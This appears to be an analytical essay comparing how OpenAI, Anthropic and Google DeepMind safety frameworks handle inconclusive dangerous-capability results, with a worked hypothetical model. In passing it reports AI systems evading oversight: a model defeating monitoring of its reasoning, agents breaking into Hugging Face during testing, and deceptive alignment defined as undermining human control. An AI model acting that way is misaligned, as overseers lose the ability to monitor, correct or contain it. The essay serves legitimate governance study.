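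OpenAI's wording gives doubtful cases less protection than clear ones. It says that models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt applies only once a model reaches the threshold. When automated tests indicate that a model "may possess or may be nearing" Critical capability, the Safety Advisory Group "retains discretion" over when to ask for a deep dive. The group therefore has no fixed duty to investigate these cases, where a mistake would do the most damage.

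The definitions also affect how early the halt can apply. For AI self-improvement, a model can reach Critical if it produces a generational improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. After three months, OpenAI would have gone through roughly three generations of models before it could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The company calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model could meet the leading indicator sooner, but it is harder to measure.

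Version 2 lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The beta version required a model to find and develop zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet discovered) "across all software projects", a standard that perhaps no system could meet. Version 2 requires such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) described the model's abilities in terms that closely match the newer wording.

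In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. As far as its public documents show, it did not do so with Astra.

### When a rival releases a comparable system

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower them only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain "more protective" than the other developer's.

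These conditions are more specific than the similar exception in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but they become easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can exceed them with very few of its own. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet, because a dangerous system is already publicly available and OpenAI's model adds less to the danger.

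OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary assessments. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account "the baseline risk from other deployments" by companies whose models have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgment, so the group could in principle accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a competitor's model is already available, without anyone announcing an adjustment.

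The capability thresholds are less prone to this drift because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and how much it speeds up OpenAI's researchers against their productivity in 2024. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore does not make an OpenAI model look less capable, though it can affect how much protection the model gets.

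### Does version 2 guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, gave the harshest answer. They sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly each pushes OpenAI's decision-makers, from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands", and found no demands for risk evaluation. They also found that OpenAI had prioritised the evaluation of only three of the 24 categories of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT.

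Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems on his own judgement. Their best evidence is the authority it gives him over decisions. He, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, can reject the group's recommendations, and can act without its participation. OpenAI made the last power explicit so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board "may" reverse them.

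Some of their other arguments are too broad. For example, they classify OpenAI's rules as requests partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary policy, including the version of Anthropic's that contained a default, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's wording is weaker than other companies'.

They also argue that OpenAI encouraged the release of models with "medium" capabilities by deleting that level in version 2, but the beta version already permitted their release. The deletion did end the published "medium" ratings, which had shown outsiders when a model was partway to dangerous capabilities. Under version 2, OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations in each area and the reasoning behind its decision for major deployments. But it no longer rates models below High, so outsiders have to work out from the results how close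 a model is to that level.

The framework contains firm language that the paper's conclusion does not mention. Models that reach High "must have safeguards" before deployment, and OpenAI requires a long list of security practices for them. If the company released a High model without safeguards, critics could point to the requirement it had broken. They could not do so if it had declined to call the model High, so the paper's pessimism is justified on that point. A default-to-higher-tier clause would narrow that gap, though the chief executive could still override it.

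### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on legal duties, covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It has three risk tiers, and for weapons and cyberattacks the upper two closely follow the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical tiers.

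The document comes closer to a written default than any other OpenAI framework. In it, OpenAI promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence.

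This accurately describes what a default-to-higher-tier clause requires, but it describes past practice. OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in this way in 2025, and Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg article from that December, that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk as it strengthened them for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI does not promise to continue this practice. It commits to "appropriate" margins, and it could argue that a different margin was appropriate for the next model.

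The tense matters more in the Frontier Governance Framework than it would in the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has named the former as the one it must comply with under California's Senate Bill 53. Wording such as "we will treat" would have given the state something definite to enforce. To enforce the existing sentence, the state would have to show that OpenAI's margin was not appropriate, which is much harder.

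OpenAI also says in this document that some tests can help rule a threshold out, "but passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". Such a test works like Anthropic's checkpoint, because passing it leaves open whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI would have a complete default if it promised to treat every such model as past the threshold, as it reports having done. Instead, it returns to its 2025 wording, a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has reached the threshold.

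One tier's definition does include uncertainty about whether a model is evading control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A model belongs in the highest tier for this risk if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". However, OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and this document has no counterpart to the instruction to halt development at Critical.

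### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building and that outside organisations would take part in the revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a rewrite of the whole rulebook.

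OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a wider review of safeguards to early evidence that Astra might be at Critical and to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. A default to the higher tier is meant to limit this kind of mistake, since a developer that must assume the worst until it has evidence would have turned monitoring on first.

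The Next Web also notes that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, a change it described as streamlining. The beta version had made that team responsible for running the tests, updating the scores and proposing changes to the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December 2026. In September it still classified Astra under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework in preparation that would codify its new training practices.

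### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In the September post, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that the documentation could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

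By November the language was firmer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to move from there to release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

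This requires OpenAI to show that a model is well enough protected and behaves well enough, whereas Anthropic's old clause required Anthropic to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. For training, OpenAI makes the pessimistic assumption that it cannot fully rely on a model's alignment, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. A model gets these protections without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous.

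The reviewers still need to estimate the model's abilities to decide how much protection is sufficient, and the November post gives no rule for uncertain estimates. Unclear test results would matter much less if OpenAI applied equally strong protections to every frontier model. It is also unclear how binding the process is. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and it published the requirement in a post, which it can revise more quietly than a framework.

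OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a trigger that would avoid the doubtful cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman to make companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gives the actual next words a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

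A numerical limit of this kind would work much like a default, because crossing it would be enough to require the safeguards, without anyone having to establish that the model could help a novice build a weapon. But perplexity is a poor guide to some of the abilities that matter. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning training could therefore make a model much better at finding software flaws without taking it past the limit, and the other evaluations would have to catch the improvement.

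## Google DeepMind's wording from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level so it can start preparing before a model becomes dangerous. When a model triggers an alert, the company reviews it, but none of the four versions of its framework has a general rule for inconclusive reviews. Version 2.0 had something close to one for a single risk, AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, but the company removed it within eight months.

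### Critical Capability Levels and the alarm below them

Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, set seven Critical Capability Levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, a model reached one of the biosecurity levels if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company counted abilities that a model would gain from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding, so testing the bare model was not enough.

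Early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a level. In 2024 each set of tests had a "pass" condition, and Google DeepMind had to be confident that a model would meet it when the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the level. In version 2.0, the company renamed this condition the alert threshold and dropped the figures. The alert now signalled that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. In version 3.1, the company can base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test results.

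A hypothetical example shows why the alert's position matters. Suppose a dangerous model would score about 80 on a test, and scores rise by up to 15 points between assessments. If the alert is set at 60, a model that scores 59 won't trigger it, but its successor will score at most 74. If the alert is set at 70, a model can score 69 without triggering it, and its successor could score 84 before the company has begun to prepare.

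### From an alert to a release decision

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind handles a model that sets off an alert in up to four steps:

1. It assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and what risk it poses, with internal and outside experts "as needed".
2. It draws up a response plan, usually built around safeguards.
3. If the model has reached the level, the company develops safeguards, tests them, and estimates the remaining risk. It adds a safety case arguing that the severe risks are acceptably low.
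4. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company can release the model only if it is.

The last two steps are required only for a model that the company has found to be at the level, so an alert alone does not change a model's tier. The glossary in version 3.1 describes a response plan as preparation for "future models" reaching the level, which lets the company treat the alert as a warning about the next model and release the current one.

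Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk cover two outcomes. If the assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no level, the company deems the risk acceptable. If it indicates that the model has reached a level, the company must satisfy the conditions for safeguards. No rule covers an assessment that indicates neither, so if the experts in the invented example disagree about a model that scores 64, the company has to choose which set of conditions to use.

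Google DeepMind recognises the problem in general terms. It notes that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company's own testers do, and that its evaluations must therefore be conservative. Conservative evaluations can make a false "not reached" result less likely, but they don't determine what happens when a result is still unclear.

### How the commitments changed

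The company loosened some commitments between 2024 and 2026 and tightened others.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming to evaluate" at fixed intervals | "Intend to evaluate" regularly | Assesses each new frontier model at first external release | The same, with an exception for low-risk releases |
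| After an alert | "Will formulate a response plan" | "Will assess" how close the model is, then plan | The same | The same, but the plan may move the alert |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | Plan "may involve" a hold | No sentence on holds | No sentence on holds |
| Release of a model at a critical level | Appropriate safeguards first | Safety case before general availability | Safety case before any external release | Review of remaining risk, with a safety case |
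| Internal use | Monitoring among the possible safeguards | Automated monitoring for models that might undermine control | Safety case before large-scale use of a model at a research level | Risk review before high-risk use of a model at a research or stealth level |

Version 1.0 contains the strongest sentence about alerts, in which Google DeepMind wrote that it would "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds". Read literally, this was stricter than a default-to-higher-tier clause, because it called for safeguards on a model that was probably still well below the dangerous level. But the company had not yet decided which safeguards went with which level and listed that as future work, so "appropriate" could have meant very little.

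The hold was also less firm than "would" suggests. Google DeepMind could avoid stopping work by introducing other protocols, and its example was a more precise set of early-warning tests. This is sensible if the original test was crude, but it also means the company could have responded to a warning by replacing the test that produced it. Whatever it chose still had to ensure that no model reached a level without appropriate security and that no model at a level was released without appropriate safeguards. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped that guarantee and wrote only that a response plan "may" include a hold. It added that following its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

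In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about holds and the one that made its commitments depend on other developers. The company could not release a model at a critical level without an adequate safety case, but it could continue training the model. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, the framework required deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not further development". Security was also a condition of further development, though the company could accept less than the recommended level if it judged existing protection adequate.

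Google DeepMind can still conclude that its own release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI can reason similarly when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting the risk of a model at a critical level with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds. Google DeepMind made the rules firmer in version 3.1 by deleting "for example".

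### Releases and internal use

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required a safety case review only before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. The month after version 2.0 came out, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. Under the framework's definition, the company could have argued that such a release needed no review even if the model had reached a critical level. There is no evidence that it relied on this argument. Version 3.0 closed this gap by extending the review to every external deployment.

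In version 3.1, Google DeepMind loosened the rule for updates to existing models. Version 3.0 required another assessment after any material increase in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google DeepMind also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. This avoids repeating tests when a model has improved only at, say, translation, but staff must judge the effect on dangerous abilities before fully testing them.

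Google DeepMind changed its test for internal deployment from scale to purpose. Version 3.0 required a safety case before "large scale" internal deployment of a model at one of the research levels. Version 3.1 instead covers "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The rule now applies to a small team that lets a model rewrite Google's access controls, but probably not to thousands of employees using it to draft emails. Purpose is a better guide to danger than scale, but the company decides which uses are high-risk.

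Neither version requires deployment safeguards for internal use of a model that has reached a weapons or cyberattack level. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

### Redefining the levels

The levels have also changed, which affects what "not reached" means. In version 2.0, a model reached one of the cyber levels if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI technology. In version 3.0, the model must instead give enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI. The new baseline makes the level easier to reach, because help that earlier AI systems already gave now counts, but the new test is harder for an outsider to apply.

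If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the additional expected harm is 20 deaths a year (0.002 × 10,000). The model has probably reached the level if "severe scale" describes the attack, but probably hasn't if it describes the expected harm. The company gives no figure for either.

The definition for machine-learning research moved from what a model could do to what it has done. In 2024, a model reached the lower research level if it "could" significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In early 2025, the wording was "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a doubling as the example. Since version 3.0, the wording has been "has been used", with no number. A model with the ability now doesn't reach the level until someone uses it and progress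 speeds up. All advance warning must therefore come from the alert, which Google DeepMind allows itself to base on its own research progress instead of test scores.

### Where doubt counts against a model

Google DeepMind came closest to a default-to-higher-tier clause in the part of version 2.0 on deceptive alignment, its term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. Version 2.0 set two levels for this danger. A model reached the lower one if it was aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that without safeguards the company could not "rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. It reached the higher one if the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs.

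The company expected to rely on one of two safety cases. The first was that the model was below the lower level and so incapable of serious damage. The second was that automated monitoring would catch it, which the company would test by having a red team try to get past the monitor. If neither argument held, the company would deem the model to have reached the higher level, without needing to show that it was deceiving anyone.

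This was in effect a default to the higher level, but Google DeepMind listed no safeguards for that level, only "future work". In version 3.0, the company dropped the passage on the two safety cases, kept both levels and called the section "illustrative only". It gave no criteria for accepting the risk.

Version 3.1 restored some force to the lower level by making it a Tracked Capability Level, which requires a review of the remaining risk. Because the definition still contains the words "cannot rule out", unresolved doubt about a model's stealth is enough for it to reach the level. The consequence is fairly mild. Google DeepMind assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it considers the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.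 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that nobody can tell which tests would decide whether a model meets it. This is a serious objection, because a company could rule out almost any capability by setting itself an easy test.

A footnote to version 3.1 applies similar reasoning to untested models. The company may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body finds the risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a capability level. Reviewers must therefore assume the worst about the model and rely on the limited release, which is how a default-to-higher-tier clause would handle missing evidence. The same approach would be much more demanding for a public release, and the company has not extended it to one.

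### What Google DeepMind concluded about its Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first test of the newer wording to attract much attention, partly because its model card was late (Fortune, 2025). According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not crossed the first cyber level for either autonomy or uplift (the help a model gives an attacker). It also concluded that the model had reached neither of the instrumental reasoning levels for deceptive alignment.

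ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces the key passage from Google DeepMind's own card of February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models set off the cybersecurity alert. The company judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave attackers too little help to be at the critical level, but said it was continuing to deploy safeguards in this area.

An alert threshold gives the company new information only the first time a model reaches it. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold, so the threshold could not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly or much closer to the critical level. The decision therefore depended entirely on the follow-up review.

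That review involves a good deal of estimation. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data on such disasters. It used them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserved attention, which is reasonable. But since version 3.0, the framework has defined the levels by additional expected harm, so the same uncertainty affects judgments of whether a model has reached one.

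Google DeepMind's wording changed with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. The company's 217-page safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. Google DeepMind wrote that it "cannot rule out" the model, without safeguards, "approaching" three thresholds: the critical levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the tracked level for stealth. For weapons, its concern was biological information.

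The wording is cautious but evasive. The company admitted that it could not exclude a danger and said it had added safeguards in response. But it said it could not rule out that the model was *approaching* the levels, which leaves unclear whether the model had reached them. An alert already means that a model may soon reach a level. The phrase is even stranger for stealth, where a model that the company can't clear has by definition reached the level.

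According to thezvi, the safeguards included filtered training data, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and action against the accounts of users who misuse the model. The company also built a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to incidents. Some of these measures may be less reliable than they sound, since Argon could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive to, although doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks.

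Google also limited access to Argon at first, giving it to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Programme while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas that Google wanted to strengthen before wider access: protection against misuse, resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which agents run. The defenders and Google's own teams received a version without the cyber safeguards.

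The restriction on Argon was temporary. Google soon announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, again for selected cybersecurity companies first. By then, Argon was available in the Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*.

Public scores do little to show how close Argon was to the cyber level. According to Hindustan Times, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 68 per cent on CWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws. OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, but the equal score doesn't show that Argon belonged in an equivalent tier, because repairing a flaw is a different task from exploiting one and the two companies define their levels differently. The dangerous-capability results are also hard to use, and thezvi found the safety report frustrating because it often gave scores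 with no way of telling what they meant.

### A safety margin or a way to explain results away

The argument for the alert threshold is that an early warning gives the company time to build safeguards. A default-to-higher-tier clause takes effect when the developer can no longer show that a model is safe, and by then the safeguards may not exist. The Gemini record offers some support for this argument. Google DeepMind reported a cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and kept adding safeguards. Seven months later, it released a much stronger model, first to a restricted group and with more extensive protections.

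Companies also have a good reason not to raise the tier automatically at an alert. A company that wants early warning must set the alert threshold low, so many models that trigger it will be below the dangerous level. If every alert required the full safeguards of the critical level, the company would have to apply them to many models that don't need them, and would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

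On the unfavourable view, the company can always find a reason why an alert does not count, because it designs the test, sets the alert, reviews the result and may then move the alert. In the invented example, if the company moved the alert from 60 to 70, a model that just escaped it would be followed by one scoring at most 84. The move would be justified if new evidence showed that the dangerous score was 95, but reckless if it was still 80. An outsider who sees only that the alert has moved cannot tell which is the case.

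The Gemini record also fits this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than its predecessor, but the company still judged that it had not reached the level. Argon was significantly more capable again, and the company still described it as possibly "approaching" the level. Each judgement may have been correct, but nobody outside the company can check them without knowing what result would have led it to say that a model had reached the level. It would help if the company published that result and the alert threshold before testing, because it would then be hard to explain away a later model that exceeded the published result.

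thezvi takes a middle position. He argues that judging all the evidence together works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

Google DeepMind could make such a commitment and keep its early alert. The alert would still trigger a review, but a model would be treated as having reached the critical level unless the review showed that it had not. Most false alarms would still end without extra safeguards, because a good review would clear models that were far from the level. The company would lose some freedom over the models that the review could not clear, and it would probably have to apply the safeguards to more models than it does now, including some that later evidence would show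 to be harmless. It accepted a version of this trade-off for deceptive alignment in 2025, when no model was close enough to make it a burden.

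## The same inconclusive result under each framework

The frameworks differ most when the evidence is unclear, and the easiest way to see how is to carry one model through all of them. Model X is invented, and the evidence about it has three parts:

- It passes 10 of 20 tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.
- In a trial, 12 of 100 novices who use it complete a set of laboratory tasks, against 8 of 100 who have the internet but no AI. Success is therefore 1.5 times as likely with the model, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.5, which includes no help at all and more than a tripling.
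- The developer planned to test whether the model could help someone obtain materials, and has not finished.

In each hypothetical case, Model X is the company's most capable model, and the company wants to release it to the public and could have the stronger safeguards ready in time, so only the model's classification is in doubt.

### Anthropic

Under version 1.0 (2023), the result depends on the pass mark the board approved before testing. If 10 out of 20 is a pass, Model X moves to Level 3. If the mark is 12, Model X stays at Level 2, and the trial makes no difference unless Anthropic had made it one of the approved tests. Anthropic could then continue training until the next round of testing, relying on its sixfold margin.

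Version 2.2, of 2025, contains the default that Anthropic introduced in October 2024, and Model X moves up in four steps:

1. Model X is notably more capable than the last model Anthropic fully assessed, so it gets a full assessment.
2. Anthropic needs "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills". Ten passes and an interval reaching 3.5 do not provide it.
3. Anthropic also needs a compelling case that it has not left a substantial threat untested, and nobody has finished testing the route through materials.
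4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that they cannot make the required showing. Anthropic must then "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

Anthropic could finish the missing test and run a larger trial, but the default would probably apply before both were done. The policy called for a decision within about a month, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks in the laboratory.

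If Anthropic moves Model X up a tier, it must also confirm that the model is far enough from the next weapons threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with expert teams. A trial with novices provides little evidence about that, so Anthropic would need different tests.

Version 3.4, the current version of Anthropic's policy, has no step that would move Model X to a different tier. Anthropic must discuss in a Risk Report "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", and it could meet that requirement by concluding that Model X is below the threshold, above it, or too close to call. Model X would probably get strong filters anyway, because Anthropic promises to maintain its Level 3 protections. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", which is a reason to finish the materials test, but the policy sets no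 deadline for the test.

### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, Model X could be either "medium" or "high", and the preparedness team has to pick a score. The choice has a limited effect on release, because OpenAI can release even a "high" model once refusals and filters bring its post-mitigation score down to "medium".

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's framework (2025), the Safety Advisory Group would normally ask for a deep dive, because half of Model X's automated tests crossed their indicative thresholds. But OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its examples of deep dives, so the novice trial already counts as one, and its result was inconclusive. The framework allows the group to ask for another study or to use its "holistic judgment" to place Model X on either side of the capability threshold.

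The unfinished materials test could delay the release. OpenAI must run all of its automated tests on every covered model before deployment, so it has to complete the materials test if that test is automated. If the test is a study with human participants, OpenAI has to complete it only if the group asks.

Version 2 still applies to the decision in 2026. Model X would get the High safeguards if OpenAI followed the precedent described in the Frontier Governance Framework, though no rule requires it to. The decision could also be quick, since OpenAI reached its August 2026 conclusion about Astra within days of the test results that raised the question.

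### Google DeepMind

Under version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2024), the company reviews Model X if the ten passes trigger an early warning. It would then apply a mitigation plan that takes into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks" and how it intends to deploy the model. Model X would probably get some safeguards, though the company had not yet decided which. If there is no warning, Model X stays at its current level.

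Under version 3.0 (September 2025), an alert leads to a closer assessment of the model. Google DeepMind described the new process as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so someone must eventually decide whether the risk is acceptable. But the evidence on Model X does not show whether it has reached a critical level, and the framework has no rule for that case.

In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google DeepMind added a tracked level for weapons. A model reaches it if its help to actors with low to medium resources creates a "material risk" of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Model X, which may have raised novices' success by half, fits this description more easily than it fits the critical level. If reviewers placed Model X at the tracked level, Google DeepMind would have to develop safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, but it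 would not need a safety case. The framework recommends no particular security level for the tracked level.

Doubt alone is enough only for stealth, so the reviewers still have to find that Model X has reached the tracked level. They could instead raise the alert threshold. That would be hard to defend when the interval reaches 3.5, but Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

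### The outcomes side by side

| Framework | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Decision-maker | Consequence for Model X | Return to the lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Pass mark set in advance | Board, by approving the tests | Moves up if 10 of 20 is a pass; otherwise stays | Revised tests, approved by the board |
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Model notably more capable than the last one assessed | Strong evidence that the skills are absent | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Moves up | No separate procedure |
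| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Regular Risk Report, or a significantly more capable release | Anthropic's stated belief | The same two | No tier decision; Level 3 protections continue | Anthropic may change safeguards if it reports the change |
| OpenAI beta (2023) | Doubling of effective compute | Score on a four-level scale | Preparedness team scores; leadership decides | Medium or high; release possible either way | Safeguards that lower the post-mitigation score |
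| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Holistic judgement | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Further review, then judgement | No separate procedure |
| OpenAI 2 with the Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | The same | Holistic judgement with "appropriate" margins | The same | Further review; High by precedent | No separate procedure |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | Sixfold effective compute, or three months | Pass condition on early-warning tests | The company | Review and a mitigation plan if the alert goes off; otherwise stays | No separate procedure |
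| Google DeepMind 3.0 (2025) | First external release | Assessment "indicates" a critical level | Internal governance body | Further review, with no rule for doubt | No separate procedure |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | First external release, with an exception for low-risk ones | The same, with a lower tracked level added | Internal governance body | Further review; may end at the tracked level | No separate procedure; the alert may move |

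### Where the burden of proof moved

By 2025, only Anthropic required proof that a model lacked dangerous weapons capabilities before it could stay in the lower tier. OpenAI came close to adopting the same procedure. It wrote in a footnote to version 2 of its framework that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI's capability report only compiles results for the advisory group to interpret, and does not have to show that a capability is absent. Google DeepMind reversed the burden of proof for deceptive alignment in February 2025 but removed that passage in September.

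None of the 2026 revisions restored a general default. Model X would have moved up a tier at one of the three companies under the 2025 texts, but it would not at any of them under the current texts. Its actual safeguards might not differ much if the companies continue to behave as they have, since Anthropic has its standing promise, OpenAI has its precedent, and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 4 Argon because of similar doubts.

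The burden of proof also affects how hard a company tries to get a clear answer. If Anthropic had run the trial with 400 people in each group and seen the same rates, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 1.0 to 2.3, ruling out a tripling. With 50 in each group, it would have been roughly 0.5 to 5. Under version 2.2, Model X would move to the higher tier after the small trial but have a better chance of staying in the lower tier after the large one, so the company has a reason to pay for the large one. A company that acts only on a finding that the model is past the threshold has little reason to avoid an inconclusive result.

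This is an advantage of a default, but Model X would also move up if it had no effect and the trial was too small to show that.

### Other developers

The latest edition of METR's survey, from December 2025, covers the three companies above and Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve policies include provisions on accountability and policy updates. Most describe dangerous levels of capability and compare them with test results, which leaves open what to do when the comparison is unclear.

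Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, said in its 2024 policy that if its models passed certain coding benchmarks before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it would halt further development until the tests were ready. This is stricter than anything the three larger companies wrote about late tests. But the commitment applies most clearly to tests that do not exist yet, and Magic could argue that Model X's materials test was ready and merely slow.

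Meta reserved the highest level in its 2025 framework for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Model X's users may have done no better than people with the internet. A model that gave significant help short of that would be one level lower, where Meta would not release it, so the inconclusive trial matters for whether Model X belongs at that level. In its 2025 framework, xAI judged its protection against weapons misuse largely by how often a model answered restricted requests, and set a limit of fewer than one in 20. Model X would have to meet that limit whatever the trial showed, so its unclear capability matters much less.

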